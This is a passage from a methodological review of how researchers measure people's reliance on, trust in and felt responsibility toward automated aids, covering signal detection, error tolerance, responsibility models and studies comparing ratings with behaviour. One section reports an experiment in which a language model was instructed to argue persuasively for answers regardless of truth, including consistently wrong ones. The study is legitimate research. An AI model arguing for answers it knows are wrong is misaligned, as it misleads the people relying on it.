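| False alarms | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Corrected false-alarm rate | 2.5 / 16 = 0.156 | 0.5 / 16 = 0.031 |
| z of the hit rate | −0.67 | 0.21 |
| z of the false-alarm rate | −1.01 | −1.86 |
| d-prime | 0.34 | 2.07 |
| Criterion | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The criteria are nearly equal, so both participants are about equally ready to override the aid, but only B tends to do so when the aid is wrong. If an employer told A to be more sceptical, A would probably override more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones. A would benefit more from learning how to find errors in a claim file.

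A positive criterion, which reflects reluctance to override, can be sensible in the claims study because correct recommendations are three times as common as wrong ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the criterion that gives the most correct decisions is the natural logarithm of 3 divided by d-prime. That is about 0.53 for B, who should override slightly more often, and about 3.3 for A, who should almost never override. This fits the earlier finding that A would have done better by accepting everything. The best criterion would be lower if following a wrong recommendation were much more serious than rejecting a correct one.

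These figures are rough because they come from so few decisions. If B had overridden one correct recommendation, B's d-prime would have been 1.53 instead of 2.07. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally whether the aid is right or wrong, and 20 claims are too few to check this.

Studies also differ in what they call the signal. *Beyond AI advice* counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. For the same decisions, this coding leaves d-prime unchanged but reverses the sign of the criterion. However, the paper includes only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI, so its values aren't directly comparable with those for A and B.

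### A test of warnings about AI

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, used signal detection to test whether telling people to be sceptical helps. Their 131 participants sorted images into two categories, first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some participants sorted abstract shapes by rules they had to learn, and others judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 images, then returned to 90%.

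One group read that the AI was very good at the task, that some errors might still occur, and that they should use its classifications. The other group read that the AI's errors can be obvious to humans, that human intuition is a useful guide to the less obvious ones, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. Both groups were told that the AI could be wrong, so the experiment compared a stronger warning with a weaker one.

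The signal in this study was the image's category, so d-prime measured how well participants sorted the images. Peters and Scharlau measured reliance as the change in d-prime between the session without advice and the one with it. Someone who relies on the advice appropriately should improve when it is right and stay about the same when it is wrong.

They estimated d-prime with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each person instead of a single number. The range is wider when there are fewer observations, as with wrong advice. The model also treats people in the same group as somewhat similar, so it pulls extreme scores based on a few decisions toward the group average. Both features would suit the claims study, which has five errors per person.

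The stronger warning slightly reduced the benefit of good advice and did not clearly protect participants from bad advice. When the advice was right, d-prime rose by about 1.4 in the group with the stronger warning and 1.5 in the other group, a small difference that was probably real, based on the model. When the advice was wrong, d-prime fell by 0.64 and 0.68 respectively, a difference that could easily be zero. Of the study's four experiments, only the laboratory version with abstract shapes showed the expected benefit from the stronger warning.

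The paper's counts of accepted advice also allow a rough analysis with "the aid is wrong" as the signal:

| | Stronger warning | Weaker warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| Correct advice rejected | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| d-prime | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| Criterion | 0.45 | 0.49 |

If anything, the stronger warning made people slightly more likely to reject both correct and incorrect advice. That is a change in the criterion, whereas a useful warning would raise d-prime. Participants read the instructions only before they started. Peters and Scharlau cite another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen throughout did reduce over-reliance.

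### Four meanings of error tolerance

Error tolerance concerns how much a person lets pass before overriding the aid or giving it up. Researchers can measure it in at least four ways:

- Errors passed: the number of wrong recommendations a participant follows before she first overrides one.
- Delay: the time between the moment when evidence of an error is on the screen and the moment when she steps in.
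- Severity: the total cost of the errors she lets through, or the cost of the worst one.
- Later compliance: the share of wrong recommendations she follows after catching one.

These measures can rank the same people differently. Suppose A and B meet the five planted errors in the same order, on claims worth $6,000, $3,000, $400, $300 and $300. A catches only the first error, and B catches only the last three.

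| Measure | A | B | More tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors passed before the first catch | 0 | 2 | B |
| Median delay before an override | 70 seconds | 25 seconds | A |
| Value of the errors let through | $4,000 | $9,000 | B |
| Wrong recommendations followed after the first catch | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | A |

An insurer worried about losses would care most about severity, and B did worse on that measure. In a car or a cockpit, delay may matter most. Later compliance is probably closest to the everyday sense of tolerance, because by then the participant has seen that the aid can be wrong. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the data, since those who try all four can nearly always find one that supports their hypothesis.

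Researchers score later compliance only on wrong recommendations, because even someone who checks every file will agree with the aid on most claims. They could also use the raters' codes to measure how a participant's rate of accepting recommendations without opening the file changes after she first catches an error.

Participants who never override a wrong recommendation have no delay to record, and the number of errors they would let pass is known only to be at least five. Leaving them out would remove the most tolerant people from the analysis. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, can include them without assuming when they would have stepped in.

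#### Tolerating an error and failing to notice it

A person can tolerate an error only if she has noticed it. If A accepted the last four errors without opening the files, A over-relied on the aid but did not knowingly let a wrong recommendation through. If A had read that the policy had lapsed and accepted the recommendation anyway, A would have tolerated the error. The count of accepted errors is the same in both cases.

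The raters' note of which tabs she opened partly separates them, but a participant who had the lapsed date on the screen for ten seconds may still have misread it or been thinking about something else. To learn more, the researchers have to ask participants which recommendations seemed wrong at the time. They could do this after the last claim and before the debriefing, while showing participants the list of claims. Participants may have forgotten their doubts by then, or may form new ones when they see the claims again.

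A button for reporting a suspicious recommendation, separate from the button for overriding it, would record doubts as they arise. A participant who reports a recommendation and then follows it has noticed a possible problem and tolerated it. However, the button may encourage participants to look for errors, so a pilot study should compare over-reliance with and without it.

### Reactions to an obvious mistake

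Psychologists have long suspected that people expect machines to work perfectly, and so lose more trust in a machine than in a person after a mistake. This idea is called the perfect automation schema. Three online experiments published in 2022 tested it with loan applications, simulated X-rays and containers at a fictional chemical plant. The experiments included the single trust question described earlier, and each had between 268 and 281 participants after exclusions.

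In three experiments, participants made ten decisions with recommendations from an AI, a conventional decision support system or an experienced human colleague. For half of the participants, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong, such as a full loan for someone with large debts and no job. The mistake lowered ratings of the adviser's reliability in all three experiments and clearly lowered trust in two. People were no more forgiving of the human colleague than of the machines, and they trusted the human more whether or not a mistake had occurred. In the X-ray experiment, mean trust was 83 out of 100 for the human, 66 for the AI and 70 for the decision support system.

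These results are evidence against the perfect automation schema, but they are weak evidence about error tolerance, because the researchers excluded everyone who followed the obviously wrong recommendation exactly. Some of those people were probably the most error-tolerant in the sample. The researchers excluded them because they couldn't tell inattention from excessive trust. This removed 19, 32 and 26 people from the three experiments, or 13% to 21% of those who received the wrong recommendation.

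The behavioural measure has a similar limitation. In the loan experiment, people who received the one bad recommendation departed further from the adviser's recommendations on average, but that average covered all ten decisions, including the bad one. Rejecting the bad recommendation would raise the average even if people then followed the adviser as before. The last three decisions alone would have given a better measure of compliance after a noticed error.

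The researchers collected these data in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and attitudes to AI may have changed since. Later experiments have used more errors. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people who had seen more failures bid only slightly less for the AI tool. Peters and Scharlau found that d-prime fell from about 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 while the advice was poor, and returned to 2.0 when the advice improved. Participants had averaged 0.95 without advice, so they must still have been using the advice considerably after a long run of errors.

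How their trust changed is less clear. According to the paper's discussion, trust fell during the run of errors and did not recover afterwards. According to its abstract, trust rose, and the signs of the published estimates fit the abstract better. The recovery in performance is therefore the firmer result, and it suggests that even many errors need not put people off an aid once it works well again.

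## Checking felt responsibility against observed influence

Suppose a participant in the claims study gives 6 out of 7 to "Some claims would have ended differently without me," an item on causal responsibility. Researchers can use her decisions to check whether that is roughly true. They cannot check the items on role and blame this way, because her role depends on the rules she worked under and blame is a moral judgment. To check causal responsibility, they need a number for how much she contributed to the decisions.

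### Influence as remaining uncertainty

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of a person's share of responsibility, based on how well the automation's output alone predicts her decisions. If the output always predicts the decision, she contributed nothing of her own. Her share grows with the uncertainty that remains about her decision once the output is known.

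For an aid with only two possible answers, Douer and Meyer's *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives this formula:

responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the person's decision and Y is the aid's recommendation. H stands for entropy, a measure of how uncertain a result is, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain result. H(X) is the uncertainty about her decision before we know the recommendation, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty left once we know it. (The paper also prints a second form of the equation, which subtracts H(X) where it should subtract H(Y).)

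Take a claims handler who accepts half of all claims, so that H(X) is 1 bit. She follows the aid 90% of the time, equally often for both of its answers. The remaining uncertainty is then

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

and her share is 0.47. If she followed the aid 98% of the time, her share would be about 0.14. If she followed it half the time, the recommendation would tell us nothing about her decision and her share would be 1. The share is clearly not the percentage of decisions she made herself, since overriding one recommendation in ten already gives her almost half.

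### Influence that does no good

Random overriding raises the share as much as skilled overriding does. Someone who catches every mistake of an aid that is wrong on 10% of claims follows it 90% of the time, and so does someone who overrides a random tenth of its recommendations. If both spread their overrides evenly over the aid's two answers, both get a share of 0.47. In the scoring example, participants A and B each overrode three of 20 recommendations. Both would get about 0.6 if they overrode the two answers about equally often, although only B chose well when to override. Researchers therefore also need d-prime or the over-reliance rate.

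The share can also be low for someone the aid never influenced. A handler who ignores the recommendations and decides every claim correctly will agree 95% of the time with an aid that is right 95% of the time. If half the claims are valid and the aid's errors are spread evenly between valid and invalid claims, her share is only 0.29. Douer and Meyer describe the share as the person's unique contribution, and in that sense 0.29 is fair, since the aid alone would have reached nearly the same decisions. But it does not show that she copied the recommendations. In the claims study, the researchers can estimate the effect of this coincidental agreement by computing the share for the unaided group, using the recommendations it never saw.

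Douer and Meyer discuss an older model of causal responsibility but reject it for this purpose. It sets responsibility at 1 / (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change before the person's action made a difference. If a handler's click settles each claim, N is 0 and she is fully responsible for every result under this model, even if she accepts all the recommendations unread. Under Douer and Meyer's formula, her share is zero. When she reports full responsibility, she may be thinking of the results she could have changed, although she changed none.

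Researchers also have to decide which decision counts as X. Carla's supervisor overruled her every time she tried to reject the aid's advice. Her share is sizeable if researchers compute it from her clicks, but zero if they compute it from the final decisions. Her low rating of control matches the second result.

Douer and Meyer's share is an average over many decisions, so it can't show who was responsible for one wrong payment. It also relies on the person and the aid behaving the same way throughout. A participant who checks the first ten claims and accepts the last ten unread would get a single number that describes neither half of her session. With only 20 decisions per person, the claims study could estimate the share much better for groups than for individuals.

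### Do ratings follow measured influence?

Douer and Meyer tested this with 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who sorted items from an imaginary factory into intact and defective by the length of a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer, but the two ranges of length overlapped. The researchers varied the overlap so that half of the students were good at the task and half were poor at it. A red or green light showed an automated system's classification of each item. Each student sorted 100 items with a system that was right 69% of the time and 100 with one that was right 87% of the time. The poor students were about as good as the weaker system, and the good students were about as good as the better one.

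The researchers compared three quantities. Theoretical responsibility is the share a person would have if she used the system optimally. Measured responsibility is the share computed from what participants actually did. For subjective responsibility, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had used the system's indications, whether they had relied on the system more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. The researchers reversed the first two ratings so that a high average meant a large contribution by the person.

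A second experiment gave 30 poor students two versions of the better system. One was unchanged. The other showed a red light so readily that it flagged nearly every defective item, but only about half of its red lights were correct.

| Student and system | Theoretical | Measured | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor student, weaker system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor student, better system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
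| Good student, weaker system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good student, better system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: poor student, better system | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: poor student, system with many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The ratings mostly rise and fall with measured responsibility (correlation 0.94), and Douer and Meyer conclude that participants judged their contribution quite accurately. However, the correlation was calculated from six group averages, so it doesn't show how well one participant's rating predicts her own influence. Douer and Meyer also compared the two measures after standardising them, which removes any general tendency to claim too much or too little. In the second experiment, the standardised values were identical, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because standardising makes any two pairs of averages identical if they differ in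 the same direction.

The ratings also depended on something other than influence. In the first experiment, only about a third of the effect of the conditions on the ratings passed through measured responsibility. In an analysis that added the students' opinions of the system and of their own ability, the opinion of the system carried more of the effect than measured responsibility or the opinion of their own ability. Participants seem to have judged their contribution partly by how good the system looked. If so, an aid that merely looks impressive might lower the ratings without making people follow it more.

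Measured and theoretical responsibility differed most when students who were poor at the task used the better system. Their best share of responsibility would have been 12%, but their measured share was 46%, because they overestimated their own ability and overrode the system too often, which is the opposite of automation bias. The larger share made their decisions worse. Their d-prime was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better by always following its light.

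The three items don't use the word "responsible", but a separate item asked whether a human aided by the system remains responsible for the classification. The poor students rated this 4.3 on average for the better system, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. Douer and Meyer also rescaled these ratings and conclude that people judge another person's responsibility much as they judge their own. But the original ratings could also mean that students thought a person can remain responsible for decisions she hardly influenced. A researcher who wants to check ratings against the entropy measure should therefore ask about contribution and avoid the word "responsible".

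### People who acted and people who watched

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated the task with 30 pairs of engineering students. In each pair, one student (the actor) sorted the items while the other (the observer) sat behind and could see the rectangle, the light, the actor's choice and whether it was correct. All the actors were poor at the task, and each pair used both the weaker and the better system. Then, in separate parts of the laboratory, actors and observers filled in the same questionnaire about the actor.

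| | Weaker system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Measured responsibility | 81% | 49% |
| Actors' rating of their contribution | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the actor's contribution | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Both groups noticed that the actor contributed less with the better system, but observers saw a smaller difference. Finally, both groups rated which system the actor had relied on more, using a seven-point scale with "no difference" in the middle. Actors averaged 6.2, strongly towards the better system, and observers averaged 5.0.

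Douer and Meyer conclude that observers gave too little weight to the system's abilities. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether the actors or the observers were closer to the truth. A drop of 32 percentage points in measured responsibility has no exact equivalent on a seven-point scale, so the actors may have exaggerated the difference.

The actors were certainly biased in one respect, because they rated their own ability at 4.3 and the weaker system's at about 3.7 although the two were equally good. Observers rated the weaker system at 5.0 if they saw it first and 3.6 if they had already seen the better one. Douer and Meyer suggest that observers who saw it first blamed the actor for most of the errors. But these observers didn't rate the system significantly above the actor, and the questionnaire didn't ask about blame for errors.

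Outside judges may be less accurate when they know less about the work. Douer and Meyer applied the model to a factory control room and report that managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the measure justified. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) demonstrates the model on operators' work, calls its analysis an initial step and recommends extending it to more complex automation. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, members of the public read about a crash and rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and its manufacturer from 0 to 100. They mainly blamed the driver, though they recognised that the automation had made her less able to avoid the crash. Some may have meant that supervising the car was her job, not that she caused the crash.

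These results support having third raters code only conduct, as in the claims study, and computing influence from the participants' decisions. If a study needs outside judgments of responsibility, the raters should see the aids in varied order and know how accurate each was. Douer and Meyer similarly suggest showing observers performance figures for the human and the system. Their observers were untrained students without a codebook. Trained raters might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

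### Reported control and the feeling of time

Researchers have also looked for signs of agency that don't depend on ratings. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency* points out, "Did you do that?" is a strange question when nobody else could have done it. One alternative is temporal binding, in which people experience a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than they really were. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) measured both binding and ratings in people who shared a task with a virtual agent called Bobby, in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*.

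Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, reported that participants felt less responsible while their "unconscious brain activity" showed closer tracking of their own actions. The journal paper doesn't support this wording. Participants rated their control rather than their responsibility, and the researchers measured how long an interval seemed to them instead of recording brain activity.

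Participants watched a circle grow and could stop it by pressing a key. They lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the most if it turned red. In some blocks they worked alone. In others, Bobby could also stop the circle, and the program made Bobby do so on 30% of trials if the circle grew large enough. A tone sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle changed colour 0.6 to 1 second later in the first experiment and 0.75 to 1.25 seconds later in the second. Participants then held down a key for as long as they thought the interval had lasted, and rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100.

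| | Alone | Bobby watching | Bobby able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, first experiment (123 people) | 68.7 | – | 63.5 |
| Control, second experiment (102 people) | 71.6 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Reproduced interval ÷ real interval, first experiment | 0.98 | – | 0.91 |
| Reproduced interval ÷ real interval, second experiment | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Le and colleagues analysed only trials on which the participant had stopped the circle, so people reported less control with Bobby even when they had produced the outcome themselves. This suggests that ratings can fall even when people lose no influence over the action. However, participants acted on fewer trials when Bobby could act (68% instead of 82% in the first experiment), and their ratings may partly reflect this sharing of the work. The drop is also not specific to AI. In three experiments in *The sense of agency when working with human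 and robotic partners*, a University of East Anglia thesis, people reported less control with a partner, whether they believed it was a human, a robotic avatar or a computer.

The evidence on binding is weaker. Shorter reproduced intervals indicate stronger binding, which Le and colleagues interpret as a stronger implicit sense of agency. In the first experiment, the data were only 2.3 times as likely if Bobby's ability to act made a difference as if it made none, and 3 times as likely when both experiments were combined. Le and colleagues also conclude that binding increased only if Bobby was able to act. The ratings support this, but the intervals don't show it clearly, because the intervals with Bobby watching fell between those in the other two conditions and did not differ significantly from either.

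The direction may also depend on the task and the comparison. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, 28 people shared a task with different partners, and their time estimates indicated a much weaker sense of agency when the partner was a servomotor, a simple mechanical device. Le and colleagues acknowledge a wider dispute about what binding measures. Some experiments have found binding between causally linked events without any deliberate action, so it may reflect a sense of cause and effect more than a sense of having acted.

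Binding therefore can't show who was right about their responsibility, and it would be a poor test of over-reliance. The difference between working alone and working with Bobby was small compared with differences between people, so we could learn little from a single participant's score. Binding also concerns the link between a key press and what happens within about a second. In the claims study, pressing the accept button has the same immediate effect on the screen whether the participant has studied the file or never opened it.

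## What studies found when they took both kinds of measure

The most direct way to test whether self-report agrees with coded behaviour would be to ask people how much control and responsibility they felt, and have third raters count how many of the aid's errors those people followed. Two studies come close. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, the driving study mentioned earlier, researchers asked about both control and responsibility but measured behaviour from the simulator's records. Bo and colleagues had coders classify over-reliance on agreeable and corrective chatbots, but mainly asked participants what they thought of the chatbots. Much of the other evidence comes from comparing trust ratings with computer logs of people's choices.

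Questionnaires and coded behaviour can agree about differences between groups without agreeing about differences between individuals. Suppose an insurer tests two versions of the claims aid, and participants report more trust in the second version and follow more of its errors. The two measures then agree about the versions, but within each version, the participants who report the most trust may follow no more errors than the others. In that case, the insurer could use the trust ratings to choose between versions, but not to identify which employees rely on the aid too much.

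### The early cockpit research and a later review

In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier and colleagues found a gap between what pilots said and what they did. A false message warned of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine, and pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, they said that such a message alone would not be enough to establish that there was a fire. Many also remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there.

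A questionnaire about how to treat warnings would have made these pilots look careful. Asking what they had checked might not have helped, because a pilot who remembers a second sign of fire will sincerely report that the evidence supported her decision. Only a record of what the instruments had shown revealed the mistake. The shutdowns may partly reflect pilots' training to react quickly to a fire, but that training doesn't explain the false memories as easily.

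Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on whether people who trust automation more also depend on it more. Dependence, their term for the behaviour, is close to reliance. They describe the average correlation across people as "quite low" and conclude that more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more.

They also examined experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. As reliability rose, trust ratings increased twice as fast as dependence. Ratings and behaviour therefore changed in the same direction, even though trust was a poor guide to which people depended on the automation most. The difference in speed is harder to interpret, because a person who already uses an aid nearly all the time can hardly use it more but may still come to trust it more. These results also concern reliance in general, not over-reliance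 specifically.

### Control and responsibility in the driving simulator

The driving study had 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and drove a 1.4-kilometre stretch of country road nine times, eight of them with automation. The car kept a constant speed, so participants only had to steer. They repeatedly overtook slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. Once in every automated drive, the car headed for a motorcycle without warning and would hit it unless the driver steered away. The researchers had told participants that the automation could make such mistakes.

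The automation worked in two ways. In shared control, the driver and the automation steered at the same time, and the driver could feel the automation's force on the wheel. In traded control, the automation gave way when the driver applied enough force to the wheel, and gradually took over again after she had relaxed her grip for more than a second.

After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" and one about feeling responsible for the driving task. The researchers had predicted 15 links between the ratings and the simulator's records but found only one. Drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the automation spent more of the drive pulling the wheel in opposite directions.

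None of the five predicted links with felt control appeared. Slower reactions went with higher ratings of control, the opposite of the prediction. The researchers suggest that drivers who react late have to make larger corrections, which may make them feel more in control. But this link is uncertain, because its p-value was 0.014 and a standard correction for chance findings across 15 tests would require a value below about 0.003. The link with feeling understood had a p-value of 0.001 and would pass.

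The researchers expected responsibility ratings to be higher when drivers took over more often and when the car departed further from the automation's target path, but they found neither link. The missing link with distance from the target path is more surprising, because that distance roughly measures how much the driver influenced the result. In Douer and Meyer's factory task, by contrast, ratings of one's own contribution mostly followed measured influence. The result for takeovers may contain a misprint, since the published slope of 0.18 has a p-value of 0.90, while a slope of almost the same size in the same set of results has a p-value of 0.17.

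The participants' written answers suggest why their responsibility ratings did not match how they drove. Some felt responsible because they had to supervise the car or would be legally or morally accountable for an accident. One knew they were responsible even when not actively steering. Others felt less responsible when the automation could have completed the manoeuvre without them, or when its force pushed them into a movement. The single question about responsibility therefore measured role, blame and influence together, and only influence should depend on how often a driver takes over.

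Two coders sorted these written answers into factors that raised or lowered the ratings. They agreed on 67% of 57 coded items, but Cohen's kappa was −0.20. Both marked a factor as present in 38 cases, and only one did in the other 19. They never agreed that a factor was absent. Because each coder marked more than 80% of the items as present, chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. The researchers preferred another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.54. The coders settled their differences by discussion, so the factors are useful for interpreting the ratings, but we can't treat the coding as highly reliable.

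The study did not find most of the predicted links, but this is also weak evidence that they do not exist. It had only 24 participants, and the researchers call their results preliminary. Their statistical model included all the driving measures at once, so overlapping measures, such as steering force and conflict over the wheel, could mask each other's effects. Most measures covered the entire drive of about 100 seconds, although the failure took up only a small part of it. Because ignoring the failure meant a crash, the study was better suited to measuring how people intervened than how many errors they would let pass.

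### Trust and the use of automation by army aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators had to monitor a system, handle radio communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. They could hand any task to the automation whenever they liked, and the software prompted them to do so when their performance dropped below a set level. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

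Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general inclination to trust automation. After each trial, they completed the 12-item trust scale by Jian and colleagues. The software recorded how often they switched the automation on themselves, how often they did so after a prompt, and how long it stayed on. Aviators who were more inclined to trust automation in general gave it higher trust ratings after the trials. Neither kind of trust significantly predicted any of the three behaviours.

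The aviators' task and workload at the time predicted their behaviour better than their ratings of trust in the automation, which did not predict whether they followed prompts. They chose to automate resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and monitoring in 24. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed prompts and 15.9 when they did not. These ratings were self-reports too, but the aviators gave them several times during each trial, close to the decisions in question.

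Ranes and colleagues conclude that there was no relationship between reported trust and the use of automation, which is too strong a conclusion for a sample of 17. With one score per person on each measure, a correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest one. Measuring trust and behaviour in each of the four trials helps somewhat, but it doesn't make up for the small number of participants.

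The behaviour the researchers measured, use of the automation, was also mostly useful. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the time the automation was on was associated with an improvement of about one point in the task score, so aviators who used it heavily may simply have been using it well. To find out whether trusting aviators over-relied on it, the researchers would have needed a separate score for the moments when it performed badly.

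### Trust, agreement and switching

A larger experiment did find a correlation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 people to imagine they worked in a university support office. Participants saw the grades and background of 15 students and judged whether each would graduate or drop out, with the help of an AI prediction. The researchers had set the predictions in advance and made four of the 15 wrong. About half the participants saw the prediction immediately, and the others gave their own answer first. In each group, about half also saw an explanation of the prediction. Nobody learned during the task which decisions were correct.

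Trust averaged 3.22 on a five-point questionnaire, and participants agreed with the AI on 73% of decisions. Trust correlated at 0.25 with the agreement rate and, among people who had answered first, at 0.25 with the switch rate. This means differences in trust account for about 6% of the differences in behaviour.

The two results are more convincing together than either would be alone. As in the medical studies, cases where people already agreed with the AI could weaken the link between trust and the agreement rate. The switch rate leaves out those cases, yet its correlation with trust was no higher. However, the switch rate was probably quite noisy because it came from only a few disagreements per person, and its correlation was less certain, with a 95% range from 0.09 to 0.39. Spillner and colleagues did not report how trust correlated with over-reliance, so the figure of 0.25 is about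 following the AI in general.

People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction were more likely to accept its wrong predictions, with odds about 1.6 times those of people who saw the prediction immediately. But answering first did not change reported trust overall. It was associated with higher trust among people who saw explanations (3.34 versus 3.09) and slightly lower trust among those who did not (3.20 versus 3.25). A product team that measured only trust could have missed the increase in over-reliance.

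The increase is surprising because an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that answering first reduced over-reliance. Participants in the student task faced no real consequences, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for university staff making decisions about their own students.

Participants who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI, but they did not follow it significantly less. A researcher who looked only at their ratings might conclude that they used it more cautiously.

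### An assistant that kept being wrong

The most striking mismatch between the two kinds of measure comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In its four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. In most conditions, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was right. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's first answer.

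In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the first four questions, the assistant was always right for one group, right half the time for another and always wrong for the third. At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. The second experiment was the same, except that its 128 students never learned the correct answers.

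| | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would follow its advice, with feedback | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Followed it on the fifth question, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Would follow its advice, without feedback | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Followed it on the fifth question, without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Students who received feedback and had seen the assistant fail four times gave it a rating of 2.5, yet 61% of them adopted its answer on the fifth question. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the fifth question was among those the student had felt least sure about, with an average confidence of 21%. A student with no idea of the answer might switch half the time by guessing. Jones and colleagues allowed for this and calculated that guessing would lead to about 40% switching on average. The 61% was significantly higher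 than that, but the difference is smaller than a comparison with zero would suggest.

The assistant was also right on about half of these fifth questions, so the 61% isn't a rate of following wrong advice. About 22 of 36 people followed the assistant, and with a group this small, the true rate could plausibly lie between 45% and 77%. Students rated the assistant after learning the answer to the fifth question, so they knew more about the assistant when they rated it than when they decided whether to follow it.

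The low rating and the high rate of following can both be accurate. A student might reasonably think the assistant is poor and still find its argument better than her own guess. On the fourth question, which came from the questions students had felt most sure about, only 35% of those who disagreed with the always-wrong assistant followed it. On the fifth, they were probably less confident in their own answer, rather than more trusting of the assistant after four failures. A general rating of the assistant can't capture this difference between questions.

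Without feedback, students followed the assistant about equally often whatever its record. They still estimated that the always-right assistant had made fewer errors, at 3.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.0 for the other two. They also rated themselves as more likely to follow its advice, but this difference was not significant. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed something about the assistant's quality without acting on it. Students may instead have based their ratings on their own earlier decisions, since they had rejected more of the always-wrong assistant's answers on the first four questions.

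### When the last piece of advice was always wrong

The third experiment is a better test of over-reliance. Its 420 students received wrong advice on the fifth question, which was always the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so following the assistant meant giving up a correct answer. Jones and colleagues also randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, which they had not done when comparing the first two experiments.

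Among students who talked to the assistant and received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the assistant had always been right before, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant. Students who had received feedback that the assistant was always right had good reason to trust it, yet that trust led most of them into an error they would not have made alone. High trust and over-reliance on one occasion can therefore follow from a reasonable reading of the evidence.

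The ratings followed the same broad pattern. With feedback, students thought the assistant with the good record was more reliable and made fewer errors. Without feedback, their estimates of an assistant's error rate did not follow its record, although they found the always-wrong assistant less persuasive and more deceptive. This only partly repeats the second experiment, in which error estimates differed even without feedback. Ratings seem to pick up some information that behaviour doesn't show, but it is not clear which rating an evaluator should watch.

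In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to another person instead of a language model, and all received feedback. People followed the language model on the last question 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a non-significant difference. Participants also rated the language model as more reliable when it had a good record, but did not do so for human advisers. Their estimates of how often the adviser had been wrong varied with the actual record for both.

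Participants could tell that a human adviser had made fewer mistakes, but they did not become more willing to follow that adviser. Answers about following advice in a real situation matched behaviour better than answers about errors did, which makes sense because they reflect an intention to rely on the adviser rather than a judgement of its accuracy.

Jones and colleagues conclude that self-reports "mostly tracked" reliance. Their evidence supports this for group averages, but it doesn't show that the students who gave the lowest ratings were also the least likely to follow the assistant. Ratings and following would probably correlate across all participants in the first experiment, because the students with the always-wrong assistant scored lower on both. This could happen even if the two were unrelated within each group.

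Jones and colleagues also coded behaviour in the conversations. Two of the researchers independently coded a set of conversations, and a language model then applied the categories to all 3,563. Agreement between the two human coders was moderate for most categories, with a median kappa of 0.62. About half of the participants asked the adviser probing questions, and 31% disagreed with it openly. The researchers used the codes mainly to study which forms of persuasion worked, but the same method could test whether people who say they questioned an assistant really did so.

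### Evidence that attitudes do predict behaviour

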